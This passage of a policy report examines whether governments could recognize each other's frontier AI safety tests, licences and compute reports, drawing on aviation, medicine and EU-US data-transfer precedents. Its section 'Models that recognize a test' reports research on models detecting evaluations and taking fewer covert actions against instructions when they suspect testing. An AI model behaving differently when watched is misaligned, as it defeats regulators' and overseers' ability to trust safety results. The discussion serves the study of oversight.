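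The agreement survived, and *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two authorities agreed to streamline approvals of advanced aircraft, with regular reviews by their leaders. Each side has a strong reason to keep the agreement going, because Boeing and Airbus need access to each other's home markets. EASA had also kept enough engineers and test pilots to do its own examination of the aircraft. An authority that had disbanded its technical staff to save money would have had to either trust the FAA again or keep the aircraft grounded.

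### Three attempts at data-protection equivalence

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, a one-way finding by the European Commission that another country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The decision for the United States covers only companies that promise to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces those promises.

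The EU's top court has struck down two of these decisions, Safe Harbor (2000–2015) and its replacement, Privacy Shield (2016–2020), in cases brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the court objected both times to possible bulk surveillance of Europeans by the US government. The court also found American standards for redress too low, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

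The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023 and is still in force. In September 2025, the EU's General Court, which ranks below the top court, rejected a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* notes that the court gave weight to new American limits on surveillance and several layers of oversight. The legal website Lawfare suggested that the judgment might reflect weak arguments by Latombe more than a strong framework. Latombe appealed in October 2025 and was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026.

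By then the US Supreme Court had also upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The EU's decision on the framework refers explicitly to the FTC's independence, and *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by Schrems's campaign group noyb, argues that the ruling undermines the framework. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath 2026) reported that Schrems had announced a new lawsuit in July, but he had not filed it by 19 November. In July the board of European data-protection authorities also asked the Commission to review the framework.

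American and European officials see no danger to the Data Privacy Framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the American official in charge as saying that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and reports that more than 3,700 organizations take part. But the officials' confidence may not matter much, because the Commission also defended the first two arrangements and lost.

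An equivalence finding of this kind can fail even when both governments want to keep it and neither has changed its privacy rules. It also depends on surveillance law and the president's power over agencies, which the officials who run the framework do not control. The Commission has replaced each failed arrangement, so trade in data has continued, partly under standard contracts that companies can use instead. A safety approval would be harder to replace if a court removed its legal basis.

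### What recognition does to trade

Most research on recognition agreements measures trade. A 2009 survey by Vancauteren for the OECD, summarized by Correia de Brito and colleagues, found three statistical studies. Two found that trade increased, and the third, on the agreement between Australia and the EU, found no effect, but it measured trade only two or three years after the agreement began. Six of nine studies based on interviews, surveys and cases reported a clear increase in trade.

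Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) found that commitments on technical barriers in a trade agreement increase trade by about 7 percent, and that common rules increase it more than mutual recognition does. Baller (2007) found that recognition encourages companies to start exporting, and that companies that already exported gained a lot in medical devices but little or nothing in telecoms equipment.

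The effects are modest because duplicate tests are only a small part of the cost of foreign rules. By one estimate, regulatory barriers cost the equivalent of 21.5 percent of the value of American goods exports to the EU. Duplicate testing probably accounts for only a few percentage points of that. If it accounted for 2, perfect recognition of tests would still leave a cost of 19.5 percent, mostly from designing and making products to different rules. In telecoms, where the 1998 agreement worked, American exporters still faced an estimated cost of 19.1 percent.

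Chen and Mattoo (2008) found that recognition agreements with restrictive rules of origin reduced exports from excluded countries, mainly developing ones. These rules reserve the benefits of recognition for goods made in member countries, so a television made elsewhere would need a second test even if a member's approved laboratory had already tested it. Correia de Brito and colleagues found few agreements with such rules, which limits how far this result applies.

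Reyes (2012) suggests another reason why poorer exporters might lose. When the EU adopted international standards for electronics, more foreign companies entered its market and existing exporters lost market share. For developing countries, the losses outweighed the gains from new exporters. Reyes studied common standards, and it is still unsettled whether recognition has the same effect.

These studies can't show whether recognition made products safer or more dangerous. Governments made the existing agreements to save exporters money, and Correia de Brito and colleagues write that the agreements have little, if anything, to do with managing cross-border risks.

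### What the successful agreements had in common

Similar rules most clearly helped regulators recognize each other's approvals. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to recognize each other's approvals of 49 types of marine equipment, and the talks were relatively easy because both already followed rules from the International Maritime Organization. The same year, the European Commission decided that more agreements like the 1998 one were worth negotiating only if the partners aligned their rules first. The United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein covers only telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and boats, the three sectors in which the 1998 agreement had worked early on.

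Long regulatory experience also accompanied success in aviation and medicine inspections, but having experienced regulators on both sides was not enough for medical devices. Correia de Brito and colleagues warn that regulators' positions harden over time, and that common standards may be easier to reach in new fields. Experience working together seems to matter more than how long either authority has existed. The FDA had regulated medicines for decades before 1998, but it accepted European inspections only after years of joint work.

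That work also gave both sides access to evidence. The FDA watched European audits, and the Europeans could read the FDA's full inspection reports. After the 737 MAX accidents, EASA could run its own tests on the aircraft. By contrast, European data-protection officials can't inspect American intelligence agencies, so they have to rely on legal promises and on oversight by other American bodies.

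There are too few successes, and these conditions overlap too much, to say how much each condition contributed. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that recognition is hardest to negotiate in heavily regulated sectors, where differences between rules cost companies the most. Green, Sterner and Wagner saw a similar pattern in carbon markets, where political resistance to a link grows with its benefit.

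## Recognizing foreign AI licences and safety tests

A country can accept another's official approval of a medicine factory or an aircraft design, but most frontier AI models get no such approval. Among the main regimes, only China's requires anything close to official permission before release, so a partner country would usually have to recognize something less than a licence, such as a test result, an audit or an incident report.

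### What each regime requires in December 2026

The table includes laws that legislatures have passed but that have not yet taken effect.

| Regime | Around release | After release | What it can recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Foreign assessment bodies, but not for frontier models |
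| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report incidents within 15 days | Federal rules on incident reports |
| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Report incidents within 72 hours | Federal rules on incident reports |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California, with the framework due from 2028 | Report incidents within 72 hours; yearly outside audit from 2028 | Federal rules on incidents, risk and audits |
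| US federal government | Voluntary testing | Incident reports, announced in October 2026 | Nothing |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks | Manage incidents and report to the science ministry | Nothing for frontier models |
| Britain | Voluntary testing | No duty specific to frontier models | Nothing |
| China | Security assessment and filing, for many public services | Regulators can take services down | Nothing |

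The EU's AI Act states frontier developers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign the code must bring in outside evaluators, though CSIS notes that they can skip this step if the model resembles one already considered safe or if they can't find a suitable expert. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, but the office does not issue an approval.

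California, New York and Illinois impose much the same duties, and all three shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. California's law is already in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of the Illinois law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit.

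At the federal level, developers have so far cooperated voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But on 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

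Several bills in Congress would do more. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would create three tiers of duties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pass a yearly audit. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether they keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

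The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days at a time on a full finding. A developer can release a model without asking first, so this power is not a licence. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

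The Senate talks on blocking unsafe models, which Stan reported in mid-September, were in trouble two weeks later. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

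China has the only regime in the table with a numerical pass mark. Under a 2024 technical document that later became the basis for a national standard, a provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions are largely about content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and privacy, so a British regulator would learn very little from a high score about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

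### Clauses that accept another regime's rules

Article 39 of the AI Act lets a testing organization outside the EU do the work of a "notified body", which checks products before they go on sale. The organization's home country must have an agreement with the EU, and the organization must meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. This is the least demanding kind of recognition because the organization would test against EU rules.

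Article 39 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices, and not frontier models as such. Its reach is limited even among high-risk systems, because developers of AI for hiring or credit scoring check their own compliance and don't need a notified body. A frontier developer could not use Article 39 to have an American or Japanese evaluation count under the EU's rules for frontier models.

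The American states have clauses that do apply to frontier models, but these accept only federal rules. California's statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule complies with the state's rule as long as it does so, and doesn't need to report to California. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

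New York's clause is also limited to incident reports. The Illinois clause is wider, and law firms' descriptions of it differ somewhat. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that federal rules could stand in for the state's requirements on safety frameworks, audits and incidents. Wilson Sonsini and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stress that a federal standard must include audits at least as rigorous as the state's to qualify at all. On that reading, a federal rule on incident reports alone would be enough for California and New York but not for Illinois.

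A federal rule could also meet some states' deadlines but not others'. If it gave developers ten days to report an incident, it would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A developer could probably follow it instead of California's rule but would still have to file separately in the other two states.

These clauses work in one direction and cover only US law. California's office, for instance, has no power to designate European or Japanese law. The clauses may also be short-lived, because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting.

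Still, California's design would be worth copying in an international link. The accepting government can still punish violations, because breaking the other regime's rule counts as breaking its own. It must also end recognition when the other regime weakens. Britain could write the same clause for EU rules without negotiating.

A bill in Illinois comes close to doing this. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is separate from the law that the state enacted, would treat developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by the EU safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice. The Illinois General Assembly would make the equivalence finding in the statute, so no state agency would have to compare the two regimes.

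That would save years of work, but the EU could change what counts as compliance in Illinois by rewriting its code, and nobody in Illinois would have a vote on it. Britain has accepted a similar position on carbon, though it has the right to comment, which Illinois would not have.

### Why the laxer licence can serve everywhere

If carbon market A issues 100 one-tonne allowances and market B issues 150, companies in the two markets can emit 250 tonnes in total, whether or not the markets are linked. A's stricter cap therefore still reduces emissions after a link.

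If two countries accept each other's AI licences, the looser country's standard applies in both. Suppose developers produce 20 models a year, and everyone can rank them by danger from 1 (least dangerous) to 20. Country A licenses models ranked up to 8, and country B licenses models ranked up to 14. Without recognition, 8 models are on sale in A and 14 in B. With recognition, developers get the riskier models licensed in B, and all 14 are on sale in both countries, including six that A would have refused.

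A third country that licensed models up to 17 would raise the number to 17 everywhere. A country that joins a carbon market adds emissions to the total that were happening anyway, whereas one that joins a recognition group can lower the standard for all the other members. It can raise the standard only if the terms of entry require it to.

Mutual recognition also spreads mistakes. Suppose A and B are equally strict, and each wrongly approves a dangerous model one time in five, independently of the other. If they examine models separately, a dangerous model gets into both markets 4 percent of the time. Now suppose they recognize each other's approvals, and a developer that A has turned down may apply to B. The model gets into both markets if either regulator makes a mistake, which happens 36 percent of the time. With five such regulators, it would get into all five markets 67 percent of the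 time.

Real regulators would often make the same mistakes because they use similar tests, so the true differences would be smaller. A simple remedy is to recognize refusals as well as approvals. If a developer had to apply to its home regulator and a refusal counted everywhere, the chance of a dangerous model reaching both markets would fall from 36 percent to 20 percent, which is still five times the chance with two separate examinations.

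The best argument for recognition is that A's strictness protects it less than it seems to. A model on sale in B can find vulnerabilities in software that hospitals in A use, even if A's regulator has refused to license it. Suppose A offers to recognize B's licences if B stops at rank 10 instead of 14. A then has to admit two models it would have refused, but B removes four that are more dangerous from its market. A is probably safer with the deal if most of the harm crosses borders, but it is worse off if most of the harm comes from local use, such as bad medical advice or consumer fraud.

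Recognition could therefore make sense for exactly the catastrophic risks that worry people most about frontier AI, provided that the strict country, A, gets something in return. If A sets no condition on B's standard, it simply gives up its own.

### Minimum criteria

Setting a minimum standard is the obvious way to stop the laxer licence from spreading, and both California's clause and the British carbon deal include one. For AI, it is hard to decide what that standard would measure.

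A minimum standard based on procedures is easy to write. Regulators could require a published safety framework, a risk assessment and an incident plan, all of which appear in most existing regimes. But developers can do these things badly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another scorecard, which graded companies on the safety promises they made in Seoul in 2024, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse.

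A minimum standard based on outcomes would be more useful, but Western regimes don't have pass marks to compare. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest. It defines an acceptable level of risk as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but does not specify whose benefits count. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100 to the United States and 10 to a partner country, and would impose expected harm of 30 on each. An American verifier could reasonably pass it because the total benefits of 110 exceed the total harm of 60. The partner would have good reason to refuse it because its own expected harm exceeds its benefits.

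The regimes also cover different harms. American state laws concentrate on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by a model with little human control and, more recently, loss of control over the model. The EU's code adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so even an excellent American assessment could omit much of what the EU wants assessed. The EU could accept it for weapons and cyberattacks, where the lists overlap, and ask developers to assess the remaining risks separately. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that product agreements also work sector by sector, so partial recognition would not be unusual.

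### Vetoes by the host country

A country could accept foreign approvals but keep the right to block a particular model. Most recognition agreements have a safeguard clause that allows this kind of exception, and European regulators used their own powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

For AI, the value of a veto depends on how the developer releases the model. A government can order a company to cut off a service that runs on the company's own computers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, people will have copied them, and an order to withdraw the model achieves little. The host country would have to veto an open-weight model before its release, so it would need to examine the model by then, and recognition would save little work.

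A host country also has to find out when something is wrong. California's law allows the state to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign regulators are not on that list, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized yearly summary, but this is too late and too vague for a government deciding whether to block a model. The summary of the FRONTIER Act also lists federal and state officials as recipients of reports, but no foreign officials.

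A foreign government can demand its own reports, as the EU does. Suppose a Californian developer's model causes a serious cybersecurity breach that meets every regime's definition of an incident. The developer has five days to report it under the EU's code and 15 days in California. From January, it will have 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A sensible company would write one report within 72 hours and send it to all of them, so mutual recognition would save it little work. An agreement between governments to share reports would be more useful than one to accept each other's deadlines, especially for countries that have no reporting law.

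If a country's market is small enough, a developer may also prefer to leave it rather than change a model. The veto then protects people there from local use of the model but puts no pressure on the developer.

### Audits

Regulators could also do more checking instead of relying as much on trust in one another. In Illinois, an AI developer's auditor will have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It will report on whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. But the developer will send the state only a redacted copy of the report, and will publish that same version with a short summary.

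A foreign regulator could therefore read almost as much as the Illinois one, which makes these audits fairly easy to share. But neither government sees the evidence, and both depend on a private firm that the developer chose and pays. In medicine, the American and European authorities made progress after they could read each other's full inspection reports, but nothing similar is available for these AI audits.

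The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's access. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework, subject to minimum requirements written by the Commerce Department. A company that sets modest rules and follows them will pass. The licensed verifiers would also judge whether the rules are good enough, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe and it had not warned of the problem.

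Verifiers might be the most practical route to recognition across borders. The FRONTIER Act defines them as organizations in "interstate or foreign commerce" and does not limit them to American firms. If the EU accepted the same organization as an outside evaluator under its code, one examination could produce two reports, each assessing compliance with one jurisdiction's rules. Telecoms laboratories have worked like this for decades. But verifiers would have only a handful of customers and would have trouble staying independent of them. The bill would have Congress's auditors report on verifiers' independence every year.

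### Access to unreleased models

A country that wants to check foreign approvals needs access to foreign models, and most of the leading developers outside China are American. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested their unreleased models since shortly after its founding in 2023, but it has no legal power to demand access.

In 2026 the US government showed how easily that access could stop when it asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. In June the administration had also issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

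The British institute is probably the best-equipped government tester outside the United States, and Britain is a close ally. If a request from Washington could interrupt its work, other governments should not assume that they could re-examine an American model whenever they had doubts. They might have to choose between accepting American results and having none. A formal link could help if it committed the home government to letting partners test.

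Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of good security practices, which is unusually direct language for an AI agreement. The two governments will also share information on capabilities and risks, using the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for sensitive reports, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

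Neither Canada nor Britain has agreed to accept the other's test results. Their plan resembles the early stage of the medicines agreement, when American and European inspectors watched each other work. But although Canada has Cohere and Britain has much of Google DeepMind, most frontier models come from companies that answer to neither government.

### What joint tests have found

In 2024, nine governments and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint exercises to see whether different institutes get comparable results when they test the same model.

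In the first exercise, in November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method and the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model could both change the results.

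Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both the safeguards and the AI systems used to grade the answers performed better in some languages than in others, and the AI graders did not always agree with human graders. A regulator in Kenya may therefore learn little from the fact that a model passed in English.

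A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were still new. The participants they named in the second and third exercises included Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States.

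These exercises were useful practice for recognition, but they don't show that institutes are ready for it. Most of the subjects tested were less sensitive than the weapons risks that would decide a licence, and the institutes were trying to find out why their results differed. Regulators who hope to rely on each other's results would still need to show that the differences are small.

The American and British institutes came closer to a real licensing decision in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. To measure hacking ability, the Americans used public challenges and the British added private ones of their own. The results suggested similar conclusions, but a score on one set could not replace one on the other.

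### Models that recognize a test

Even a perfectly standardized test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline. Newer models are probably better at this.

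Models that spot a test can skew its results by behaving differently. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test, and more when the researchers removed that suspicion.

A safety test could give much less protection if models recognize it. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 9 of them. Then 91 models pass, of which 1 is dangerous. If models recognize the test and it catches only 3, then 97 pass, of which 7 are dangerous. A regulator that accepted the certificate would then get very little protection from it, and a second regulator that repeated the same test would learn almost nothing new.

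Regulators can compare results most easily if they all use the same published test, but a published test is also the easiest for models to recognize and for developers to train on. Different, secret tests catch more problems but are harder for a foreign government to evaluate. A reasonable compromise would be for institutes to agree on how to define risks, score results and report uncertainty, while each keeps its own test questions private. Each institute would then have to trust the others' questions without seeing them, or inspect them under strict confidentiality.

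Because a model may hold back during a test, foreign evidence of danger is safer to accept than foreign evidence of safety. If a British test shows that a model can write a working attack on a power grid, Japan can trust that the model has that ability. If the model fails to write one, it may lack the ability or it may have held back. Countries could therefore start sharing warnings and refusals based on today's tests, but they would need better tests before accepting each other's approvals.

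Approvals would also go out of date quickly. A licensed medicine stays the same for years, but developers keep changing their models and may add tools or new ways to customize them after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification" and let regulators decide what qualifies. Two governments that recognize each other's approvals would also have to agree on which changes qualify, or a model could need a new examination in one country while its old approval remained valid in the other.

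## Shared measures of computing power for reports and levies

Two regulators who disagree about whether a model is safe can still agree on how much computation its developer used to train it. Compute is therefore AI's closest equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide, the common unit that lets carbon markets link. It can be expressed as a number, it comes from machines that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, and several laws already refer to it. Compute reports and AI levies could both be based on it, and they might be easier to link than licences because neither requires a judgement about safety.

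### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a developer can contest this presumption, and that the European Commission can put a model in the same category on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Most of the American texts in the table set the threshold ten times higher.

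| Law or proposal | Training compute | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Commission can add models | In force |
| California's frontier law | More than 10²⁶ | Some duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue test as in California | From January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ | None on revenue | Senate bill |
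| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | 10²⁵ or more | AI receipts above $200 million | Senate bill |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Separate reports on very large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ | Ban, not a report | Private proposal |

The biggest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering survey of ways to monitor AI hardware. At that pace, they cross the tenfold gap between the thresholds, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, in about 20 months. The Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act, so matching the thresholds would be legally fairly simple if the governments wanted to do it.

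### What goes into the count

The same number can still mean different things in two places. Developers usually train a model in stages. They pre-train it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at tasks. They may also use a model to write synthetic data, which is artificial text for later training.

The EU counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California's statute counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8×10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 2.5×10²⁵ to generate synthetic data and 1×10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.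 The total is 1.15×10²⁶ with the synthetic data and 9×10²⁵ without it. If two countries both set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would have to report in a country that counts synthetic data but not in one that leaves it out.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about which compute to count. A model may make thousands of attempts at a task before training updates it, and those attempts can use most of the compute in that stage. PPC Land describes the EU's test as whether the compute contributes directly to updates of the model. That probably includes the attempts, but a linking agreement should state whether they count. It should also specify which operations count, since California includes both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones.

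Companies that adapt other companies' models are a further complication. Under EU guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it must document only its changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further work by the original developer always counts as part of the same model. If a company uses 1×10²⁵ operations to modify another firm's model that was trained with 9.5×10²⁵, the EU does not treat it as the provider of a new model. On a literal reading of California's law, however, the company has made a frontier model, because the two amounts total more than 10²⁶.

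The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) set out two ways to estimate the total number of operations used in training. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed do 8×10¹⁸ operations a second together, so they reach 5×10²⁵ operations in about 72 days.

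The architecture-based method estimates operations from the model's size and training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore also takes about 5×10²⁵ operations. Developers may choose either method and should make the estimate before pre-training starts, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. An authority that doubts a figure could ask for both estimates, because a false figure is harder to support with two sets of records.

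### One training run in two regimes

Suppose the developer of this 5×10²⁵ model sells it in both Europe and California. Because the developer expects to pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, it must notify the Commission. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The EU's duties on evaluation, risk and incidents then apply to the model, unless the developer successfully contests the presumption.

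The same run reaches only half the computing threshold in California's frontier law. The developer therefore has no duties under that law for this model, and the state may never learn of the model.

If the EU agreed to accept Californian filings in place of its own notices, there would be no filing for it to accept for this model. If the EU treated the missing filing as compliance, it would lose track of the model, and if it still required a notice, the link would not reduce the developer's paperwork. Based on Epoch AI's estimate from May, about fifteen of the eighteen models above the EU's threshold would be in this position.

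Recognition could also work in the other direction, with California accepting EU notices. These cover every run above California's threshold, and California could ignore the smaller runs. But the EU would then do the collecting and get no information back.

A common threshold would fix this. Governments that can't agree on one could still separate the report from the other duties. California could ask for a short notice at 10²⁵ and keep requiring safety frameworks only for models above 10²⁶. This ought to be easier to get through a legislature, since a notice costs a developer much less than a safety programme.

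### What authorities would exchange

A useful compute report can be short. It needs to include the developer's name, the amount of compute and how the developer calculated it, and the run's location, dates and status (planned, under way or finished).

Even this much information is sensitive, because a rival that knows the total compute and the size of the model above can work out that the developer used about 16.7 trillion tokens of data. A notice filed before training also reveals a company's plans, and the locations of large computing sites interest foreign intelligence services. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. US and European medicine regulators needed a separate confidentiality agreement before they could exchange complete inspection reports.

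Authorities could reduce the risk by exchanging ranges instead of exact figures. A notice might state only that a run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Both regimes could apply their thresholds to that range, and competitors would learn little from a leak.

However, authorities can't add up bands. Suppose a developer that wants to avoid notice rents chips in three countries and does 4×10²⁵ operations in each. The full run is 1.2×10²⁶, but the authorities in each country see a run well below 10²⁶. To catch this, they would need running totals for each customer and a way to know which customers share an owner. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

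The best reason to link compute reports may be that governments could add up these totals across borders and see the combined figure, which none of them could see alone. Most other links save companies from doing the same thing twice.

### What outsiders can check

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of confirming them. The survey rates 20 possible mechanisms, five of which concern monitoring, by how close they are to use.

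| Check | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and technical records | Chips, hours, networking and power used by a customer | Misses companies' own data centres and runs split between providers | Available now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Nobody has tested it properly against deliberate disguise | Available now where companies cooperate |
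| Customer identity checks | Who controls a large purchase of compute | Customers can divide orders between providers or countries | Near term |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Other heavy computing uses power too | Available now for coarse detection |
| Counters built into chips | Operations performed | No working prototype designed for this purpose | Needs research and development |

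Classification software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, which is good enough for a first screening but weaker as evidence against a developer. If 1,000 large jobs included 20 undeclared training runs, and the software was right 95 percent of the time on every kind of job, it would correctly flag 19 of the runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so an inspector would have to examine 68 jobs to find the 19 runs.

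Power use is hard to hide at this scale. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. If each chip in the 20,000-chip run draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run uses about 670,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A power company would notice, but it couldn't tell the run from a large climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring gives false alarms.

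Counters on the chips themselves would measure computing power more directly. Nvidia's H100 chips already have some, but the company designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By that estimate, even if chipmakers had started when the survey appeared in April 2026, secure counters would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest.

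What authorities can verify depends a lot on whom they are checking. Britain and Canada, for example, could check a developer's report against billing records and electricity bills, which would probably catch careless or moderately dishonest companies. A treaty between rivals has to guard against a government that hides a run in its own data centre. Ansari concludes that the tools most needed for this are the least mature, and suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, because no equipment will prevent every attempt. For the next few years, shared compute reports look more practical as links between friendly governments than as the basis of a global agreement.

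### How well compute tracks capability

Developers keep learning to do more with a unit of compute, so its effect is not fixed like that of a tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that can help design a dangerous virus and takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 3.3×10²⁵ in 2027, 1.1×10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7×10²⁴ in 2029. It would fall below California's threshold by 2027 and the EU's by 2029, although it would be just as dangerous. The rate of improvement is invented, but any steady rate would eventually have the same effect.

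Developers can also reduce the compute needed to train a capable model by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. A model often performs better when it uses more compute to work through a question, but neither region counts this compute because it is used after training.

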